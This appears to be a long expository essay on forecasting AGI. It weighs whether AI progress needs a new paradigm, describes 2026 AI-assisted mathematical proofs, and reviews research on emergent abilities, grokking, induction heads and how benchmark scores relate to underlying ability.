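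Even if generality is binary, the first general system could be a poor one. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but unlike most earlier machines, it could be programmed for almost any calculation. Computers have since become billions of times faster without becoming more general in that sense. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thus accept that there is a threshold but think AI has already crossed it. If they are right, rising scores since 2023 have measured how well general systems work, and no further reorganisation is needed.

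Ruthenis and the other two disagree about the same models. Ordinary test scores can't settle the disagreement, because a large enough stock of special-purpose skills could produce the same answers as a general mechanism. François Chollet's distinction between skill at a task and efficiency at learning new ones suggests a better test, using tasks that no stock of skills covers.

### A different kind of AI

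Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects general intelligence to require a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He points to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which repeats much the same circuitry about 100 million times and learns everything from vision to mathematics. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the human genome's less than one gigabyte of information. People invented farming, science and rockets with that one brain design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack.

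Byrnes argues that language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early because they don't have to rediscover what people already know. A brain-like AI would start from nothing, so for most of its development it would be worse than existing chatbots and attract little attention or money. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work that language models could not, nearly all the research would be finished. Byrnes guesses that it would then need between zero and 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, and that going from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman would take two years at most. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. It was hard to get such a program to the level of a skilled person, but little extra work was needed to take it far beyond that.

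If Byrnes is right that general intelligence requires a new algorithm, language models' benchmark scores measure progress in a different technology. The scores could reach 100% decades before the new algorithm appears, or a month after it.

Christiano's expectation that weaker versions will come first applies here too, since half of a brain-like algorithm should be useful for something. Byrnes replies that people sometimes overlook profitable ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases, but he concedes that this is rare. He also argues that a gradual rise would need some obstacle that is slow to remove, and he can't think of one. His failure to think of one is only weak evidence against a gradual rise, because engineers often discover obstacles only when they start building.

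Byrnes's estimate of the hardware is even more uncertain. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train and run a human-level AI. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a high-end card. He could reply that the algorithm may not need a number for every connection, but no one can check this until someone finds the algorithm.

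The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander grants the premise that AGI needs a new approach and disputes what follows from it. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $a$ years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that the wait ends within $t$ years is

$$P(t) = \frac{t}{a + t}$$

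The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old when Alexander wrote. The formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the periods are 16 years and about five. AGI could therefore still be near even if it needs a new paradigm. But the formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance as important as the transformer takes more than 27 years, so it supports very wide uncertainty more than an early date.

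Alexander argues that forecasters should keep extrapolating from language models. He expects companies to adopt a new approach when more computing power stops improving the old one's results, and progress to resume from that point at the same rate. Byrnes disputes that progress would resume from there. If a new algorithm needed only a thousandth of the computing power that language models used in 2022, there would be no reason to expect it to start where they stopped. Alexander's argument makes the need for a new paradigm a weaker reason for complacency, but it doesn't show that anyone could use today's scores to predict when that paradigm will arrive.

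### Continual learning

People who think language models lack something essential most often name continual learning. Developers adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, during training, and the weights normally stay fixed when people use the model afterwards. The model can still use new information in its context window, the text it can process at one time, and can save notes to read later. But it does not get better at a job over a year the way a new employee does.

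Over thousands of years, millions of people invented language, mathematics and industry without being given any textbooks. In a thought experiment, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the same time without new training data, and he doubts they would build up knowledge in that way. He thinks storing knowledge in notes is a poor substitute for storing it in weights when each new idea depends on many earlier ones.

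One remedy is to keep training the model on its own answers. This works best where checking them is easy and reliable, as it is for computer code and formal mathematics. For advice on running a restaurant, a reliable check could take months. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and a harder one 40% of the time, and always makes the same mistake otherwise. Training it on its answers in the proportions in which it gives them changes nothing, because it already predicts those proportions. Training it only on its most common answer to each question raises the first score to 100% but lowers the second to zero, because the model then always repeats its mistake on the harder question. If something can check the answers and remove the wrong ones, training on the rest raises both scores to 100%.

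A model also doesn't have to learn within its own lifetime, because each generation can teach the next, as human generations do. A developer could collect a week of experience from a million copies of one model, keep whatever had proved correct or useful, and train the successor on it. In the population model above, the fraction retained would be almost 100% for anything in a file, but it is unclear how much real knowledge each generation would add.

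In 2026, language models still relied mainly on these substitutes: long contexts, saved notes and periodic retraining. The most striking evidence of how far the substitutes can go comes from mathematics.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that the real part is always exactly ½.

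The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the argument.

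On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Williams describes it as stronger than the one OpenAI released in September.

Weaker versions of the Riemann result came first, as Christiano's argument would suggest. In August, Anthropic had described a partial result that Claude found unintentionally while trying and failing to prove the hypothesis. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported a proof that the real parts of the zeros stay at least some fixed distance below 1, a much looser limit than ½. But these results gave only about three months' warning. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

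The Riemann proof also bears on continual learning. Seventeen million lines are far more text than a language model can process at one time, so Alpöge and Claude had to build later parts on earlier ones stored outside the model's weights. In early 2026, Byrnes doubted that a model could retain a new concept outside its weights and build on it for months. That doubt now looks too strong, at least where a program like Lean rejects every faulty step. It is less clear how much of the long-range direction came from Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account of Alpöge guiding Claude for months, and contrasts this with OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

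### What the results refute

Language models have helped to prove theorems that nobody could prove before. These results refute the common claim that such models can only restate or lightly rearrange their training data. They also count against Byrnes's description of imitation as naturally limited to existing human knowledge. By early 2026, however, he had stopped predicting a general plateau and allowed that language models might keep improving in some directions, as chess engines have.

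Deutsch's claim is harder to refute, because his defenders can point out that the proof explains very little so far. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at an English version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it unreadable. Romero also quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, who says that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

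This is true of the Riemann proof but not of AI mathematics in general. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results by how well people have digested them. First is a human-readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluid flow, written by three mathematicians with heavy AI assistance. The Navier–Stokes proof, which is readable but incomplete, is second, and the Riemann proof is last. Human experts have also unpacked the October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine. AI has also contributed to criticism, which is half of Deutsch's account of thinking. Torres reports that when a mathematician posted a colleague's 940-page human-written proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, readers used AI models to find problems in it within about eight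 hours.

A better defence is that a person chose the problem. To pass Altman's test, a system must be able to say why it picked quantum gravity, but here Alpöge made the choice to pursue the Riemann hypothesis. Romero quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse." Yet anybody can ask a language model to list open problems, pick one and justify the choice. Deutsch would presumably reply that the choice was not really the model's own, but he would then need to say what would make it so.

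The defence closest to Deutsch's argument is that the target is fixed. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so the search for one has the same kind of predetermined, testable objective that Deutsch grants to chess programs. On this reading, the Riemann hypothesis was the same kind of problem as a very hard chess problem, and solving it is compatible with everything he wrote in 2019.

That keeps the claim intact but makes it matter less. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize such problems because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If a fixed target is enough to produce those, much of what people call creativity doesn't require general intelligence in Deutsch's sense. AI could then transform mathematics, and perhaps any other science with reliable checks, without being general in that sense.

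### Does the claim predict anything?

Popper, on whom Deutsch relies, held that a scientific theory must rule something out. Deutsch's claim does, because he says that developers will have to abandon setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. An AI trained that way would refute him if it passed Altman's test. But he offers no measurement that would show an AI getting closer, and he suspects that testing could even hinder the creation of an AGI. A forecaster who accepts his claim therefore has a reason to ignore benchmark scores but no other way to measure progress.

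A defender of this view could also predict that, if AI succeeds only by searching for fixed targets, its gains should remain much larger in fields with automatic checks than in fields without them. Williams raises this possibility, imagining models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The prediction is testable, but such a gap could also persist because training is easier where answers are easy to check. Steady gains in fields without automatic checks would be more informative, because they would count against the defender's view.

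Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said before the Riemann proof that the company's GPT-6 Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics". A defender could also predict that this will remain true of every system trained on fixed objectives, and mathematicians could check by watching which concepts their colleagues adopt. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos, proposes a related standard in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* (2026). He argues that proofs used to be a good proxy for understanding, and that universities should now also give credit for original "motivated explanations". An AI that regularly produced good ones would be doing something very close to what Deutsch calls thinking.

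The Riemann proof may be an early test of Deutsch's claim. Torres reports that Tao, on a first look, found that it draws on much of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. Mathematicians don't yet know whether the proof's 17 million lines combine known methods on an enormous scale or contain a new idea that explains why the hypothesis is true. If they find such an idea, and the records of the work show that it came from Claude, defenders of the claim will have to explain how a search for a fixed target produced it.

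## Do neural networks change abruptly as they learn?

Researchers have watched general mechanisms replace special-purpose ones on a small scale, in networks simple enough to analyze part by part. Nobody can yet watch one general mechanism replace many special-purpose ones inside a large commercial model.

A neural network learns by making predictions on examples and adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, which measures how far off the predictions were. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. An abrupt change could appear during one training run or between finished models of increasing size. The public argument began with comparisons between models of different sizes.

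### Emergent abilities

As companies trained larger language models, the loss fell smoothly and predictably, but scores on some tests did not improve in the same way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

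One test was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), where the score jumped. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did far better. The benefit of a prompting method could also be emergent. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step worked better than asking for the answer alone only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

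GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, failed the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed. A model may therefore only need to be larger, even when its failure seems to call for a new kind of AI. Wei and colleagues also expected that better training data could bring out an ability in smaller models.

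### The objection from scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and a test gives credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{20}$.

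| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 points to the score, while the smaller step from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 46. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would report that a hopeless model had suddenly become competent. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and his co-authors looked at the digits in addition problems instead of the whole sums, and found that larger models got gradually more of each answer right.

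Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They also measured the loss on six of their emergent tasks, and it improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they doubted that compounding errors could be the full explanation, because many emergent tasks only require a model to pick an option from a list.

But multiple choice also has a cut-off. A model gets no credit until it rates the right option above the others, even if it has been giving that option more and more probability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore scores the probabilities directly, using copies of models saved during training, on MMLU and a similar Chinese test, C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities) all began to improve at the same point, once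 the loss on the training text had fallen below a certain level, so smoother scoring did not remove the bend. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that even in Schaeffer's own analysis, about 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tests, stayed abrupt.

The objection is strongest against the idea that these abilities are unpredictable. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) stresses that the objection does not make all-or-nothing scoring wrong. A payroll department needs every digit of a sum to be right, so even if per-token accuracy rises smoothly, a model goes from useless to useful for that department over a short range of accuracy. The same applies to long tasks in which one mistake ruins the result.

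A network may also change how it solves a task even if its score improves smoothly, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it has.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data, such as arithmetic tables with some entries missing. The networks memorised the entries they saw. Long after that, some of them went from chance to perfect accuracy on the missing entries. The researchers called this grokking.

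The best-understood example is modular addition, which works like a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used a clock with 113 hours, giving 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right, while its accuracy on the others stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

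They then worked out how the finished network adds. It places every number on a circle, so that the number $a$ becomes the angle $wa$. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$ sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The first layer of weights supplies the sine and cosine of each angle. The middle of the network combines them using an identity from school trigonometry,

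$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the matching one for the sine. This amounts to turning a clock hand by $a$ and then by $b$. For each possible answer $c$, the output layer then turns the hand back by $c$ and computes

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

With one circle, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. The network therefore learned on its own to use five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and add their scores. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is too high by one scores about −2.

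Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation by deleting parts of the computation. Removing everything from the output except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been noise. The network did worse than random guessing when they instead removed the directions inside it that carry those frequencies.

Knowing the final method allowed them to go back through saved copies of the network and measure how much of it was already there. Their "restricted loss" measures how well a copy does with only the five frequencies left in. Their "excluded loss" measures how well it does on the training pairs with those frequencies taken out, which hardly matters to a network that is still reciting memorised answers. The two measures divide the training into three periods:

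| Epochs | Results on unseen pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Poor | It memorises the training pairs and does not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still poor | The circle method forms and gradually takes over on the training pairs |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Sudden improvement | The memorised answers disappear |

The test results therefore stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network built the circle method, which would later solve the test. They jumped when the network dropped memorisation, which had been interfering with the circle method. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, drove this change because the circle method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The networks never grokked this task without weight decay or a similar rule, and they generalised without a delay when they had enough training data.

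Grokking supports much of what believers in a reorganisation say, because one way of working replaced another and the change could not be foreseen from ordinary test scores. But Nanda and colleagues emphasise that the new mechanism grew gradually, and they deny that grokking is a sudden shift. Both descriptions are right, because the score jumped while the circuit behind it made steady progress that the right measure would have shown. Nanda and colleagues could devise that measure only after reverse-engineering the finished network, and they say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

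The delay also depends heavily on the training setup. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Chance also plays a part in what a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces a two-layer network's final features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random initial differences favour some features over others.

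Large language models train on far more data than the networks in grokking experiments, and make far fewer passes through it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking transfer to training at that scale. The grokking experiments show that a network can make steady internal progress while its score stays flat, but they don't measure how often this happens in the models that people use.

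### Induction heads

Language models also undergo a fairly general abrupt change when they form induction heads. These are components of transformers that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. For example, if the invented name Tobrin Vashley appears early in a story and "Tobrin" comes up again, induction heads let the model guess that "Vashley" comes next, even if it had never seen the name before the story.

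Barez and colleagues recount 2022 experiments in which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied how induction heads form. Olsson's group measured how much a model learned from the text in front of it by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. A model that uses context well does much better at the 500th. This measure changed sharply in a narrow window of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

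Olsson's group also tested whether the link was causal. An induction head normally relies on another head in an earlier layer, which is why models with one layer never acquire the ability. The researchers changed the architecture so that one layer could do both jobs. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. This is much stronger evidence of causation than the coincidence in timing.

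In later controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues, however, which the survey also describes, many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and their contributions added up to a sharp change in the model as a whole. A behaviour can therefore appear abruptly even when no single part of the network changes abruptly.

### The same network, trained many times

Most published curves of ability against size use only one training run per size, because large runs are expensive. Each run starts from random weights generated from a seed, a number the researcher picks. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on long addition, using 200 different seeds at each size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

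At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that could not. As the networks got larger, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Suppose that share is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. Someone who trains one model at each size will most likely see two failures followed by two successes, and report that the ability emerged at the third size. Another team using different random seeds could find it at the first size or not at all.

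Size does matter in this account. In the experiments that varied depth, no network with fewer than three layers learned to handle the longer numbers, and the first successes appeared suddenly at three. Typical runs succeeded only in larger networks, so a forecaster who takes the published jump as the point where an ability becomes possible will place that point too late.

The same team then tested real language models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Training these from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so the team made 80 versions of each model by scrambling its final attention layer and output layer, then continued training them on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Versions of the smaller model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All 80 versions of the larger model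 scored around or above 25%. The split in the smaller model remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

Random guessing on a test with four options would score about 25%. The models that scored near zero had failed to give valid answers at all. The difference between seeds was whether the model had learned how to take a multiple-choice test, which is a real but modest skill.

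Their grammar experiment is closer to the idea of rival mechanisms. Small networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, based on sentence structure, and a superficial rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, which means that they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most networks scored 100% because they had settled on the correct rule, and a few scored zero because they had settled on the superficial one.

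Chance may matter less in ordinary pretraining. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of language models trained from different random seeds, in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, though some runs differed substantially.

### Breakthroughs inside a smooth curve

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for abrupt changes that don't show up in the loss curve. They treated a network's weights as a position in a space with millions of dimensions, and training as movement through that space. They picked a few dozen directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply. For each token in a test set, they calculated how much of the improvement came from movement in each direction, then grouped the tokens that improved at the same time.

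Their first network was a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1, as in 47 + 38. When the researchers grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, carries made up at most about half of any group. The purest group from their own method was 97% carries. About 36% of the groups from their method had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

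They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and found groups that matched points of grammar, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from arithmetic, because the researchers chose the final labels after seeing what was in the groups, and people are good at finding a theme in almost any list of sentences.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a sharper change in an even smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters. Hong and Hong trained it letter by letter on Shakespeare, using five random seeds. Between about epochs 230 and 250, several statistics of its output shifted together, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Around the same time, the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5.

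The paper presents its statistics as an answer to the scoring objection, but they all start by sorting words into correct and incorrect. A model that gets half its letters right will complete about 13% of three-letter words, and one that gets 80% right will complete about 51%. Longer words would therefore appear quickly even if accuracy per letter rose smoothly. The shift may be real, but this experiment can't distinguish it from the effect Schaeffer described.

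Barez and colleagues review the wider literature and conclude that the way models are scored explains some reported cases of emergence but not others. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations. Barez and colleagues think it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a new mechanism.

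### How many jumps make a smooth line

The quantization model of Eric Michaud and colleagues explains how abrupt learning and a smooth loss curve can coexist. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate units, each of which it either has or lacks. Some units help with a large share of text and others with hardly any, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

Take a simple version in which every token requires exactly one skill, and skill number $k$ is the one required by a share

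$$p_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

of all tokens. The first skill covers half the text, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. If the network has learned the first $n$ skills, the share of text that it still gets wrong is

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

After learning 9 skills, the network fails on 10% of tokens, and after 99 skills, it fails on 1%. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the overall failure rate from 1.00% to 0.99%, which is too small a change to notice on a graph, but on the tokens that need that skill, the network goes from always wrong to always right.

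More generally, if $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. This is a power law, the same kind of smooth curve researchers find when they plot the loss of real language models against their size. In real text, predicting one token often takes several skills, so even the loss on a single token can fall in stages. That is why Kangaslahti and colleagues separated the improvement on each token by direction.

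The model is a hypothesis about real networks. Smooth curves alone can't confirm it, because skills that improved gradually could also produce them. The carrying result is better support, because in that case a skill appeared abruptly while the average was flat.

### From single skills to AGI

A smooth loss curve is thus poor evidence against a reorganisation, because an ability can matter a lot to people even if little text requires it. Internet text might rarely require whatever distinguishes a general intelligence from a large stock of skills, in which case a model could acquire it, or fail to, with almost no effect on the loss.

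The same reasoning gives little support to the view that AGI will arrive in a jump. In the quantization model, skills differ mainly in how often they are needed to predict text. After a network has made 10,000 small jumps, we should expect the next one to be small too. AGI would arrive abruptly only if many abilities improved together because they all depended on the same thing.

Such a change should be detectable. Continuous measures of unrelated abilities, such as translation, planning and geometry, would all start improving faster at the same point in training. If researchers retrained the model from other random seeds and stopped near that point, the runs would split into two groups, one ahead of the other on every ability. The successful runs would share a mechanism that the others lacked, and disabling it would weaken all the abilities at once. A jump in one test score, like the one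 on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, could not establish such a change without this other evidence.

The bend in MMLU's average score, which appears even under continuous scoring, may not reflect a jump in general intelligence. The average covers 57 subjects, but they all share a format. The experiments with Qwen2.5 make it plausible that one narrow skill, answering with a valid option, let the models use knowledge they already had in every subject. Researchers who find many scores rising together have to rule out such a common bottleneck before calling the rise general intelligence.

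Induction heads come closest to a sudden, general improvement. They help with text on any subject, they form in a narrow window of training, and an intervention showed that they cause the improvement. But they form very early, and the models need vastly more data before they are very useful. A system can therefore acquire a general-purpose mechanism abruptly and still be far short of AGI, much as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said of the first general computers.

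There is no direct evidence of an abrupt change across a whole system. In 2023 Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts" in larger models. Experiments since then have mostly found more abrupt changes in individual skills. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the training loss of their 80 runs, the values formed a single smooth hump, while the same kind of plot for MMLU showed separate clusters. The runs differed abruptly in one skill but not in their overall ability to predict text.

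This absence would be stronger evidence if researchers had searched the largest models in the same way. Nobody trains a frontier model 80 times to compare the results, and the method of Kangaslahti and colleagues requires frequent saved copies and a lot of computation even for models thousands of times smaller. A system-wide change in a frontier model could therefore have gone unexamined.

Predicting abrupt changes in advance is harder still. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which an internal structure forms before the ability that depends on it. For example, the circuits that recall facts form during a plateau, before a model's factual knowledge improves. But in nearly all such cases, researchers identified the structure in the finished model and then traced it back through training. One of the few forecasting methods, from Charlie Snell and colleagues in 2024, trains small models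 further on a chosen task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual. The method uses the size of that shift to predict whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

A forecaster can use that method only for an ability that has a test and training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, similarly requires any claim about emergence to specify the sequence of models and the quantity to be measured. It is easy to specify both for three-digit addition. A prediction that AGI will emerge at some scale usually specifies the models but not the quantity.

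## What does a saturated benchmark say about the distance to AGI?

Forecasters who specify a quantity usually choose a benchmark score, and scores have risen fast. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version. Scores have risen more slowly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The best score was 8% in the January 2025 paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced the test. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2%, with tools, for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

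Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so 14 months is normal. It is harder to determine whether those 14 months brought AGI closer, and by how much.

### Why a score is not a distance

Schools have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different exams, and item response theory, as Epoch AI notes, grew out of educational testing for that purpose. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability $\theta$ and each question has a difficulty $b$. The chance of a right answer is

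$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

so it depends only on the gap between the two. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Take a test whose questions all have difficulty 0, and four models, each three units more able than the one before:

| Ability | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

The first two steps each add about 45 points to the score, and the third adds fewer than five. If the models came out a year apart, a graph of their scores would appear to show two years of rapid progress and then almost none, although ability rose by the same amount every year. Earlier progress would also have been hard to see in the scores, since a model at −6 would have scored 0.2%.

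A saturated test therefore gives only a lower bound on ability. A model with a 94% chance on each question would get all 48 questions of a test right about once in 20 attempts. A perfect score is good evidence that ability is at least 2.8 units above the questions' difficulty, but it can't distinguish 3 units from 30. Doubling the number of questions raises the bound by only about 0.7 units.

Suppose AGI corresponds to some ability $\theta^*$, and ability grows at $v$ units a year. The remaining time is

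$$T = \frac{\theta^* - \theta}{v}$$

The test gives a minimum for current ability, $\theta$, and its earlier scores give a rough estimate of the growth rate, $v$. But the results give no information about $\theta^*$, the ability AGI requires. With an ability of at least 3 and growth of 3 units a year, AGI is at most one year away if $\theta^*$ is 6, but could be nine years away if $\theta^*$ is 30.

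The formula can also be turned around to estimate how fast ability was rising while a test still worked. The gap between ability and difficulty is $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, which gives these figures for FrontierMath Tier 4:

| Model | Released | Score | Ability relative to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | July 2025 | About 5% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | −0.5 |
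| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 |

Between these models the score rose by 8 points in three months, then 25 in five months, then 60 in six. On the ability scale, the monthly rates are about 0.35, 0.3 and 0.7. So the shape of the curve explains the first apparent speed-up but not the second, when progress on this test does seem to have doubled in pace. The last rate is uncertain, though, because the problems had been revised, OpenAI may have used a stronger harness than Epoch's, and scores this near the top are very sensitive to single answers. On a test of 48 problems, one more mistake would lower the last ability estimate by about 0.7 units, but the March estimate by less than 0.1.

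### Joining the tests together

One way to measure progress past a test's ceiling is to link the test to a harder one through models that took both. Suppose one model scores 27% on an easy test and a second, newer model scores 88%. By the formula, the first model is one unit below the test's difficulty and the second is two units above it, so they are three units apart. The second model also scores 12% on a hard test, which puts it two units below that test's difficulty. A third model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above. The third model is therefore three units more able than the second and six more able than the first, though the first and third never took the same test.

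Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They worked with 1,324 overall scores, because results on individual questions often aren't public, and they gave each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ the slope. If a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes models from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the slope is shallow and the benchmark stays useful for longer. Ho and colleagues therefore warn that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead, because those benchmarks may simply have had steep slopes.

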